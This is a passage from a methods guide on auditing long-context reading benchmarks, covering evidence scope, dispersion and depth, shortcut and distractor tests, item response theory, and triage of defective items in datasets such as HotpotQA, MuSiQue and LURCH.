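*Beyond Context Length* gives formulas for the first three properties and applies them to LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions on long texts. Suppose a text has L tokens, S of them belong to the evidence, the first evidence token is at position a and the last is at position b. Then:

scope = S / L

dispersion = (b − a + 1 − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the text that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if the evidence includes the text's first and last tokens, with other text in between.

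For example, a 10,000-token text might have two evidence spans of 100 tokens each, with the first starting at token 1,001 and the second ending at token 6,000. Scope is the share of the text that is evidence, which is 200 / 10,000, or 2%. Dispersion is the share of the non-evidence tokens that lie between the two spans. There are 5,000 tokens from the start of the first span to the end of the second, and 4,800 of them aren't evidence. The whole text has 9,800 non-evidence tokens, so dispersion is 4,800 / 9,800, or 0.49.

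Dispersion depends on the text around the evidence as well as the distance between the spans. Adding 10,000 tokens of background after the second span would lower dispersion to 0.24 without moving the two spans closer together. Adding the same background between them would raise it to 0.75. Adding a third 100-token span halfway between the other two would leave it almost unchanged, at 0.48, even though the reader would have one more fact to find. An auditor should therefore report the number of spans and the distance between them in tokens alongside dispersion.

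To measure depth, the auditor draws the steps from evidence to answer as a graph. Each node is one lookup or inference, and arrows show which steps use the results of others. Depth is the number of nodes on the longest chain ending in the answer. For example, to find out which of two films came out first, a reader looks up both dates and compares them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is 2, and it would still be 2 with ten films. Depth also doesn't reflect how hard each step is.

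The table applies these measures to the ferry items, counting words instead of tokens and treating whole sentences as evidence. The last row covers the fourth property, wording, and leaves out common words such as "the" and "does".

| | Item A (fare) | Item B (arrival time) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sentence, 12 of 76 words | Two sentences, 15 of 76 words |
| Scope | 16% | 20% |
| Dispersion | 0 | 12 / 61 = 0.20 |
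| Depth | 1 | 2 |
| Main words of the question that the evidence contains | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 in the departure sentence, none in the crossing sentence |

Item A is span lookup, and item B is a two-step question. If the passage were part of a 5,000-word guidebook chapter, scope would drop to 0.3% or less for both items. The relevant text would be harder to find, but item A would still be span lookup.

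### Word overlap and the best-matching sentence

These figures describe the route that an annotator expects a reader to take. To find out whether a shorter route works, an auditor can start with a test that needs very little computing:

1. Drop common words from the question and reduce the others to their stems, so that "cost" matches "costs".
2. Count how many of the remaining words each sentence of the text contains, and pick the sentence with the most.
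3. Check whether the reference answer is in that sentence.
4. Give a model only that sentence and ask the question.
5. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the full text and on no text.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, ran this kind of test on twelve reading datasets. In SQuAD, the sentence that best matched the question contained the answer for 76.3% of questions. Passages average about five sentences, so a random sentence would contain the answer about a fifth of the time. On the questions where the best-matching sentence contained the answer, BiDAF, a reading model of the period, scored slightly higher with only that sentence (82.8 F1) than with the whole passage (80.6 F1).

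They also cut every question to its first two words, and BiDAF still solved 22.4% of the SQuAD questions. If a passage mentions only one date, a reader can answer a question that starts with "When did" by finding that date. The ferry passage mentions only one price, so "How much" is enough to answer item A. If the passage also gave the price of a bicycle ticket, a reader would need more of the question, but item A would still be lookup.

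Sugawara and colleagues advise against keeping only the questions that survive both tests, because this can introduce new biases. Their annotations show that it can also favor questions the text can't answer, which always survive a test for lookup because the evidence is missing. They read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, where "hard" meant that BiDAF or a similar model got nothing right from the question's first two words and the best-matching sentence lacked the answer. In 10 of the 12 datasets, the hard questions more often needed background knowledge. But in ARC Easy, a set of science questions, 30% of the hard questions were unsolvable from the text, compared with 3% of the easy ones.

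Step 5 matters because a model can score well with no text. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, gave the language model BERT altered versions of ten datasets. The table shows its accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets.

| Dataset | Full text | Best-matching sentence only | Words shuffled within each sentence | No text |
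|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 52.7% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 40.3% |
| MCTest | 87.8% | 50.3% | 70.6% | 32.5% |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 61.7% |

On MultiRC, BERT scored 61.7% without any text, 67.9% with only the best-matching sentence, and 78.0% with the full text. The single sentence therefore provided only 38% of the gain from the full text. Its score was 87% of the full-text score, but this is weak evidence that most questions take just one sentence, because both scores include what BERT could get without any text.

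As with deletion tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. An item that a model reliably solves from a single sentence doesn't require a second sentence, but an item that the model misses might still be solved by a stronger model. The auditor also has to repeat the runs, because a model can guess the answer to item B from half of its evidence. A model that sees only "The first boat leaves Velm at 7:40" can rule out 7:40 as the arrival time and will then guess correctly a third of the time.

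### Shuffling and deleting words

The 2019 study paired twelve reading skills with edits that should make each skill unusable. For example, averaged over the ten datasets, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score on passages without words such as "the" and "of", 78.5% when the words within each sentence were in random order, and 95.4% when the sentences were in random order. Sugawara and colleagues concluded that most of the questions BERT could already answer don't necessarily test grammar or complex reasoning.

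BERT's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 62.1 when the words in each sentence were shuffled, but it reached 82.4 after training on passages shuffled in the same way. Part of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input, so the drop measured without this training overstates how many questions need the word order.

Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly from RACE, a set of school reading exams, and shuffled all the words in each passage. BERT then got 75% right, but people could find a reasonable basis for an answer in only 30%. BERT probably used links between the options and the passage's vocabulary. The percentages are rough with only 20 questions, but the gap is large.

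A reader may also be able to guess a deleted word and still use it. Annotators could guess the missing small words in 55% of the SQuAD questions they checked, though none of those words were needed for the answer. Current models are likely to be better than BERT at reordering a scrambled sentence, so a correct answer from shuffled text is now weaker evidence than it was in 2019 that a question doesn't depend on word order.

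Shuffling words within sentences tests whether an item depends on grammar, not whether it takes several reasoning steps. A reader who gets "Velm 7:40 leaves first at boat the" and "minutes takes 35 crossing the" can still add the two numbers and answer item B. The question "Who sold the boat to whom?" takes one sentence and no inference, but nobody can answer it once the names are out of order. To test whether an item takes several steps, an auditor should withhold whole sentences and leave the rest intact.

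### Adding a sentence that matches the question

Instead of taking text away, an auditor can add a sentence that looks like the answer but isn't. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for 1,000 SQuAD questions in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by swapping words for opposites and names for similar names. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
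2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

They put the new sentence at the end of the passage, where it was least likely to disturb references between the existing sentences. With this addition, the average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

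That figure comes from a harsh version of the test, which tries up to five sentences on each model and keeps the one that lowers its score most. With one sentence picked at random, the models' average was 46.6. People's F1 score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the harsh version, partly because taking the worst of several attempts lowers the score even if nobody is distracted. With one random sentence, it fell to 89.2. The fair comparison uses the random-sentence scores, 46.6 for models and 89.2 for people.

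For item A, the auditor could add "A day ticket for the Velm museum costs 21 crowns." This sentence shares every main word with the question and gives one of the wrong options, but a careful reader will still choose 14 crowns. A sentence about a second ferry company with its own day ticket would be a bad choice, because the question would then have two answers. For item B, the auditor could add that the first mail boat of the day from Brin reaches Osker at 8:05. At least two people should solve each altered item before any model does.

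A wrong answer to an altered item shows that the model matched words on that item. But the altered items may not require reasoning, even if the model scores lower on them. Adding the museum sentence makes Item A harder, but the item's depth is still 1 because the reader only has to check what each ticket is for.

### The dispute over HotpotQA

HotpotQA is the best-known benchmark whose questions seemed to need several steps of reasoning. Crowdworkers wrote each question from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and the benchmark adds eight others as distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that can't combine paragraphs. It reads each of the ten separately, proposes an answer from each and keeps the one from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain an answer. It reached an F1 score of 67.1, compared with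 69.8 for the best published system at the time.

One question asks for the former name of an animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

People could take such routes too. On 200 bridge questions, in which the first paragraph identifies something that the second describes, graduate students had an F1 score of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. Another group, which didn't get the first of the two needed paragraphs, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

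| What makes the question solvable | Share |
|---|---|
| It takes both paragraphs | 27% |
| The distractors are weak, for example because only one paragraph is about an animal | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| The question asks for a single fact | 8% |
| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

These figures don't mean that three-quarters of HotpotQA is lookup, because the sample excluded comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, and the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on most of those. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, reports a later split of the whole development set into 3,426 questions (46%) that a single-step model could solve and 3,979 that it couldn't.

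Better distractors could fix the 35% of questions in the second row of the table. The question about the animal, for example, would require both paragraphs if several paragraphs described animals with former names. The 26% in the third row have to be reworded whatever the distractors are, because each question contains two descriptions that are each enough to identify the answer, and the writer has to remove one.

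Better distractors were hard to find. Min and colleagues replaced the eight distractors with the paragraphs most likely to mislead their one-paragraph model, and its score fell to 46.8. After training on distractors chosen the same way, the model recovered to 60.1, so much of the drop had come from its not having trained on such distractors. Adding more distractors didn't work either. With 500 distractors and both needed paragraphs in the pool, the model still scored 53.1.

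### Building questions whose steps connect

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), by the group that later built MuSiQue, says a model performs "disconnected reasoning" if it doesn't use one supporting fact to select and use the other. To test for this, the auditor removes one fact and records the model's answer, then restores it and does the same with the other. If a trivial rule for combining the two outputs, such as keeping the more confident answer, gives the reference answer, the model didn't need to connect the two facts.

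Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain why adding steps to a question doesn't stop models from skipping them. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability p and can answer the last step without the earlier results with probability r. If errors are independent, following a chain of k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ at most. With p = 0.9 and four steps, that is 66%, so if r is 0.7, a model does better by skipping the first three steps. With only two steps, following the chain would succeed 81% of the time, more often than skipping. A question therefore needs an r well below pᵏ to favor following the chain, and adding steps makes this harder because it lowers pᵏ.

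They built their questions from single-step ones so that they could check each link:

1. Collect single-step questions from five datasets, and drop those that none of five trained models can even partly answer.
2. Pair questions where the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" leads to the final answer.
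3. Drop the pair if models can answer the first question without any text.
4. Hide the linking name in the second question, so that it asks who succeeded an unnamed person. Drop the pair if models can still find the answer among ten paragraphs.
5. Join the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps.
6. Add distractor paragraphs, found by searching with the linking names left out, until each question has 20 paragraphs.
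7. Have crowdworkers turn each structure into one natural question.

A further step splits the questions into training and test sets that share no single-step questions, answers or supporting paragraphs. The result is 24,814 questions. Step 4 was the strictest: only 26.5% of the second questions passed it.

The table compares the result with two older benchmarks. The figures are F1 scores, and the second row comes from the test for disconnected reasoning.

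| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

When Trivedi and colleagues left out the filtering in steps 3 and 4, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. A language model worded the questions in that comparison, which may explain some of the rise. With a random split into training and test questions, the same model scored 85.1 because it could reuse what it had memorised. An audit of a benchmark that has a training set should therefore check for overlap between the training and test questions before attributing high scores to flaws in the questions themselves.

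MuSiQue's filters used models from 2020 and earlier, so we only know that those models couldn't skip a step in its questions. Tao and colleagues' deletion test found that models released in 2026 usually still answer the questions after losing one supporting fact. But an auditor can easily repeat step 4 with a current model. For any two-step item, the auditor writes the second step as its own question, hides the part that comes from the first step, and asks it with the full text. If the model repeatedly answers correctly, the first step isn't needed.

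### Taking away the matching words

HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions usually share words with their evidence, which helps a model find it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap from the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to find one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses NOLIMA, the text mentions that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share no distinctive words, so a search for "Dresden" finds nothing.

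At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models tested at the time lost about half of their short-text performance, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) allows a comparison with an ordinary question-answering task.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
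|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do far better. The tasks also differ in ways besides wording. Still, changing how Qwen2.5-7B handles word positions raised its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. The change added no knowledge about opera houses, so many of the model's earlier failures must have come from not finding or not using the relevant sentence.

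NoLiMa poses a problem for an audit of text dependency because its text omits the fact that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden. By the strict definition, the evidence is insufficient, and a model that has never learned this fact will fail however well it reads. One version of the test in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by adding a second sentence that states the missing link. Another adds a sentence that contradicts what the model has learned about the world. Models also have to cite the sentences that support their answers. An auditor can then distinguish models that lack the background fact from models that overlook the sentence about Yuki.

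Wording a question differently from its source text makes the evidence harder to find, as in many of QuALITY's timed questions, but doesn't by itself add a step of reasoning. An auditor should record word overlap and depth separately, because a benchmark can have low overlap even if none of its questions has a depth greater than 1.

### Do the measures predict which items models miss?

LURCH is the largest attempt so far to relate these properties to the scores of current models. It contains 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, selected from an initial pool of 323,040. The selected questions come from 17 of the 26 original sources. The evidence makes up 0.66% of the typical text, and 65% of the questions have a depth of 2 or more.

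Two of LURCH's filters affect how to interpret its results. The makers dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the text. They acknowledge that other models might still answer some of the remaining questions this way, and none of the models they later tested is Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a source didn't mark its evidence, they kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the selected passages alone in all three attempts. This guards against lucky answers but also removes difficult questions. If the model is right 80% of the time, a question has only a 51% chance of passing (0.8³). LURCH therefore probably has too few questions that are hard even for a reader with all the evidence, the questions for which depth should matter most.

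Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every question three times. The makers then fitted this regression:

expected score = σ(task + model + β₁ × length + β₂ × scope + β₃ × dispersion + β₄ × depth)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The "task" and "model" constants account for some sources being harder and some models being better than others. The four measures are on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how the predicted score changes, in percentage points, when one measure moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task and the others stay fixed.

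| Measure | All 17 tasks | 95% interval | Nine tasks where depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |

All the associations are in the expected direction. The last column is the better guide to depth, because in the other eight tasks the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are equal, so those tasks add zeros to the average. Length also matters more when evidence is scattered. Scores are 2.0 points lower on longer texts than on shorter ones when dispersion is high, and 1.1 points lower when it is low. The makers call the 2.0-point decline sharp, which overstates its size.

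The effects are small and inconsistent. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already included task, model and length reduced its prediction error by 0.58%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on questions with larger scope. Questions with both high dispersion and high depth were the hardest group, 8.0 points below average for their task and model, but 62% of them came from SciTrek, a set of counting and comparison questions about scientific articles. Among questions with high dispersion, deep ones scored 6.7 points below shallow ones, but only 0.8 points below when SciTrek was excluded. The measures are useful for describing what a benchmark contains, but they are poor predictors of which individual items a model will miss.

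The regression also can't show that scattering the evidence causes errors, because questions with scattered evidence may differ from others in the same task in ways that none of the four measures captures, such as vaguer wording. An auditor can test the effect of scattering directly by moving background paragraphs. In the 10,000-token example, one version could place the two evidence spans next to each other and another could place them 8,000 tokens apart, with the same question, evidence and total length. This test works only if the text still makes sense in the new order.

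### How far to trust a depth label

Two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, drew the reasoning graphs for LURCH from the question, the reference answer and the evidence. They assigned the same depth to 65.6% of the questions, depths one step apart to 31.6%, and depths further apart to 2.8%. The rank correlation between their depths was 0.48. A one-step difference matters between depths 1 and 2, because that is where the line between lookup and reasoning falls.

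Two auditors compared the graphs for 20 questions on which the models' depths differed, but their reviews didn't settle the disagreements. One auditor found both graphs acceptable for 18 questions, while the other did so for only 3 and usually preferred Gemini's. The makers used Gemini's graphs throughout. For a smaller benchmark, it would be safer to have two annotators label depth independently and to report the results for lookup and multi-step items with and without the disputed ones.

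Annotators also need a rule for steps that only restate earlier ones. If an annotator splits item A into "find the ticket sentence", "note that the price is 14 crowns" and "conclude that a day ticket costs 14 crowns", it seems to take three steps, though the last only restates the second. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured depth in the written answers of 6,834 training examples and merged any step that only reworded an earlier one. This reduced the depth from 3 or more to 1 in 486 examples. They note that their measure counts the steps written in an answer, not how hard the question is.

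Even when everyone accepts a depth label, it describes only one way to reach the answer. LURCH's annotators worked backwards from a known answer and a given set of evidence, so they had no reason to look for a shorter path. A quarter of LURCH (1,663 questions) comes from HotpotQA, where Min and colleagues had found many such shortcuts. LURCH's much longer texts may have removed some shortcuts that relied on weak distractors, but they can't remove those in questions where part of the wording already identifies the answer. If a model repeatedly answers a "depth 2" item from one sentence, or with the linking name hidden, the auditor should record the item as solvable in one step and keep the annotated depth beside it.

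## Measuring difficulty and separating hard items from defective ones

Because scope, dispersion and depth predict models' failures poorly, auditors also measure difficulty directly, as the share of test takers who get an item wrong. But a defect in an item also raises that share. If the writer of item B had made an addition error and recorded 8:05 as the reference answer, every model that added correctly would be marked wrong, and the item would look like one of the hardest in the benchmark.

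### Why failed items are so often defective

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are defective, and a model happens to match the reference answer on 10 of those. If it answers 90% of the sound items correctly, it fails 95 sound items and 40 defective ones, so defects account for 30% of its failures. A stronger model that answers 98% of the sound items correctly fails only 19 of them, but it still fails about 40 defective ones, so defects account for 68% of its failures. Keeping only the items that this model fails would raise the benchmark's defect rate from 5% to 68%.

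In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in their multiple-choice bioengineering questions. The questions have no source text, but the review method would suit a reading benchmark. From the results of 21 models, they took the 20 questions with the fewest correct answers (at most three each) and 20 that every model answered correctly. Experts from 17 research groups then voted on all 40 in shuffled order, without knowing which set each question came from. They wanted changes to 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. Their usual complaints about the hard ones were ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and more than one defensible answer.

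That 80% is much higher than the 27.8% found in *MMGist*, partly because it includes questions that only needed rewording. The experts wanted to remove just two of the 16. A quarter of the easy questions also needed changes, even though 21 models had agreed with the reference answer.

Question writers can produce the same effect by trying to defeat a model. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, had crowdworkers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of text, from children's stories to passages from law-school admission tests. Half the questions came from workers who earned a bonus for each question that the model UnifiedQA got wrong. Two other workers then answered each question, which counted as valid if at least one chose the writer's answer. By this lenient test, 8.0% of the ordinary questions and 11.3% of the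 adversarial ones were invalid.

Much of the added difficulty applied only to UnifiedQA, the model that the writers were trying to fool. Its accuracy was 72.4% on the ordinary questions and 27.1% on the adversarial ones, a drop of 45 points. The average accuracy of eight other models dropped by 14 points, from 81.6% to 67.4%.

### Measuring difficulty for people

Measuring human accuracy on an item takes many readers. If 60% of all readers would get the item right, the share who do so in a sample of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and in a sample of 30 by about nine. Three readers are therefore too few to rank sound items by difficulty, though they can expose a wrong reference answer in a solvability check.

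Auditors can also record how long readers take to answer, but this measure is crude because the time includes reading the passage as well as thinking about the question. Asking several questions about one passage and timing each answer separately would help.

Easily measured features of a text cannot replace human readers for measuring difficulty. The table shows how strongly several of these features correlated with human accuracy on Sugawara and colleagues' questions, and includes answering time for comparison. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is no relationship.

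| Feature | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage length | 0.009 |
| Reading level, by US school grade | −0.06 |
| Average frequency of the passage's words | 0.004 |
| How unexpected the sentence structure is | −0.01 |
| Time spent answering | −0.16 |

Even answering time, the strongest of these, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Each item's accuracy was estimated from only a few readers, which adds noise and weakens every correlation in the table, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger. But benchmark makers shouldn't expect longer or more technical passages to produce harder questions.

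Difficulty for models isn't a good guide to difficulty for people either. On the questions that both validators had answered as the writer intended, people scored 95.8% for children's stories and 91.8% for magazine articles. The models averaged 74.7% and 80.8%, so the texts that were easier for people were harder for models. Questions about numbers, logic, and time or place were more common where the gap between people and models was large. When Sugawara and colleagues measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type of question was significantly harder than the others. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so these gaps will have changed since.

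A current model might be able to judge how hard an item is for people, even if it makes different mistakes than people do. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a model compare pairs of reading items and choose the harder one. The model judged each pair eight times, four times in each order, to cancel out any tendency to choose the first item. A pair's score is the number of judgements that match the intended order of difficulty minus the number that don't, divided by eight. Six matches give (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, which passes the threshold of 0.4.

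This procedure selects pairs that the model rates consistently, but consistent ratings may not reflect what people find difficult. Hwang and colleagues relied on it because no public collection combines items that vary in controlled ways with answers from large numbers of learners. They also asked human experts to compare items, but an expert's opinion of difficulty isn't a measure of learners' error rate. An auditor who wants to use a model's difficulty ratings should first compare them with the results of about 30 readers on a few dozen items from the same benchmark.

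### Pass rates and item response theory

A panel of models is easier to assemble than a panel of readers. The auditor asks every model each question several times and calculates the question's pass rate, the share of answers that match the reference answer. The pass rate is a reasonable measure of difficulty for those models, and the pattern of passes and failures can often distinguish a hard question from a broken one. In the invented example below, two of six models pass each question.

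| Model's score on the rest of the benchmark | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.83 |
| Item with a wrong reference answer | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −0.62 |

The last column is the item-total correlation, which relates passing the item to scoring well on the others. The best models pass the hard item but fail the defective one, because they work out the true answer and the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Two weaker models pass the defective item by guessing the option in the key.

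Item response theory, which test makers developed for exams, describes the same pattern with a formula. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, on a scale where the panel's average is usually 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. The constant e is about 2.718. Software estimates θ, a and b from the table of right and wrong answers by searching for the values that make those answers most probable.

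Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. For a strong model with an ability of 2, the exponent is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5, so P = 1 / (1 + 0.223) = 0.82. For an average model with an ability of 0, the exponent is 1.5 and P is 0.18. If the discrimination were −1.5, the strong model would have an 18% chance and the average model an 82% chance. An ability that helps on the rest of the benchmark shouldn't hurt on one item, so negative discrimination is a reason to read the item.

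The two-parameter formula lets a weak model's chance of answering correctly fall towards zero, so many test makers add a third parameter for guessing on multiple-choice items. With four options and random guessing, the probability becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × P, where P is the two-parameter probability. This raises the average model's chance on the item above from 18% to 39%.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain when the warning is justified. They start from the common practice of summarizing a model's ability with one average score. If that score contains everything the benchmark reveals about ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula in which every item has the same discrimination. Under that model, every item correlates positively with the total score and no two items correlate negatively.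 An item that breaks this pattern either has a fault or measures something else.

Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by the average correlation between an item and all the others, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. The method did better with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Small panels of models wrongly flag many sound items. If a sound item's true correlation with the total score is 0.2, a panel of 20 models will show a negative correlation about one time in five, compared with about one time in 25 for a panel of 70. Models that share training data give similar answers, so a real panel is less informative than its size suggests.

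A sound item can have negative discrimination if it tests a different skill from the rest. In a benchmark that is mostly arithmetic, a question about the tone of a letter may favour models that are worse at sums. Some defective items have positive discrimination. The stronger models may have learned the answer to item D, on the new boat's capacity, from a copy of the company leaflet in their training data. If so, they will answer 180 and the weaker ones won't, so the item will look excellent.

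The statistic is also undefined for an item that every model fails, because the scores on that item don't vary. These are the items an auditor most needs to sort into hard and defective, and someone has to read them to do that.

There is little other evidence for the method. In *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well models write benchmarks, human raters found fatal flaws in 5 of 146 items. Models that wrote more items with negative discrimination also tended to produce more fatal flaws, but the correlation of 0.40 has an interval from −0.60 to 1.00, which is compatible with almost any relationship. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another way of screening items by models' responses, and likewise treats its flags as a guide for reviewers, not as confirmation of a defect.

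### Triage of the items that strong models fail

To sort failed items, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. **Check the scoring.** Read what the models actually wrote. Truong and colleagues had people inspect the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as one public leaderboard scored them. About 30 had a fault, and in some 28 of those the scoring program was to blame. It accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", for example. Correct the program and score the answers again before going further.
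2. **Re-solve the item blind.** Put the item through a solvability check, with the reference answer and the models' answers hidden. Mix in some items that the models passed, as Ye and colleagues did, so that readers don't expect every item to be faulty.
3. **Inspect the evidence.** Mark the sentences that support the reference answer, and then look just as hard for support for the models' most common answer.
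4. **Compare the answers.** Set the readers' majority answer and the models' most common answer beside the reference answer.
5. **Decide.** Correct, reword, drop or keep the item, and record the reason.

The table gives the usual decisions.

| Readers | Models | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the reference answer | Give various wrong answers | The item is hard | Keep |
| Reach the reference answer | Agree on a different answer | A tempting mistake, such as 7:40 for item B | Keep, if the text rules out the models' answer |
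| Agree on a different answer | Give the same answer as the readers | The reference answer is wrong | Correct it |
| Split between two answers | Split, or favour one of the two | The question is ambiguous | Reword or drop |
| Report that the text lacks the answer | Decline or guess | The evidence is missing | Restore the text or drop |

When the readers all fail an item in different ways, it may be broken or just too hard for them. The auditor can then show them the reasoning behind the reference answer and ask for objections. If they accept every step, the item is hard and should stay. An expert should confirm this, because people accept a plausible argument more readily than they produce one, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than a blind solution.

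Readers and models can also agree on a wrong answer when the reference answer is correct, if the question writer meant to catch a common misreading and they all made it. The auditor should rule this out before correcting the item.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to separate ambiguity from difficulty. They imagine giving only a task's instructions to five experienced people in the field. If most of them would understand what a passing answer has to contain, the task is sound, however hard it is. For a reading item, the five people would also get the text. Item B passes easily, but "When does the Osker ferry start?" fails because it is ambiguous.

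An audit that reviews only failed items will nearly always raise the models' scores, because it misses the items on which models match a wrong reference answer. The auditor should also put a random sample of passed items through the same steps and report how many needed correction.

### The platinum benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, applied a simple version of this triage to fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well, to find out whether the last few errors came from the models or from the questions. They gave each question to several leading models and personally inspected every question that at least one model missed. They corrected the reference answer if that was the only fault, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the cleaned versions "platinum"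 benchmarks.

Reading comprehension was among the worst categories for defective questions. Vendrow and colleagues report problems in up to 30% of the examples, but their own counts for one set are higher. From three sets of 250 questions each, they removed 41, 66 and 86 (34% of the last set). They corrected another 16 in total, so they removed or corrected 209 of the 750 questions, or 28%.

Most of these problems are less serious than a wrong answer. Many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable response, which matters less if a person or a capable model judges the answers. Other faults came from SQuAD 2.0's deliberately unanswerable questions. One reads, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because a crowdworker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

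The faulty questions accounted for 77% to 91% of the models' errors on the three reading sets. On the set that lost 86 questions, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, or from 22% of the questions to 6%. On a set of high-school maths questions, however, faults explained only 5% of the errors, so an auditor can't assume that the last few errors on an old benchmark come from faulty questions.

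The method misses any defective question on which all the models match the reference answer, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge. Truong and colleagues later found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the platinum revision had missed, although they also counted scoring faults, which Vendrow and colleagues did not. Inspecting every question that any model misses can also be a lot of work. If 20 models each independently missed a random 5% of the sound questions, a person would have to read about 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). Models tend to miss the same questions, so the real figure would be lower.

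Correcting a benchmark can change models' rankings as well as their scores. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues automated the inspection with Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. It reads each task's instructions, reference answer and scoring program, and reports any issue it finds, citing the file that proves it. An issue is major if it makes the task practically impossible to understand or pass as written, and minor if a competent person could work around it with some effort. A second mode also reads records of models attempting the task.

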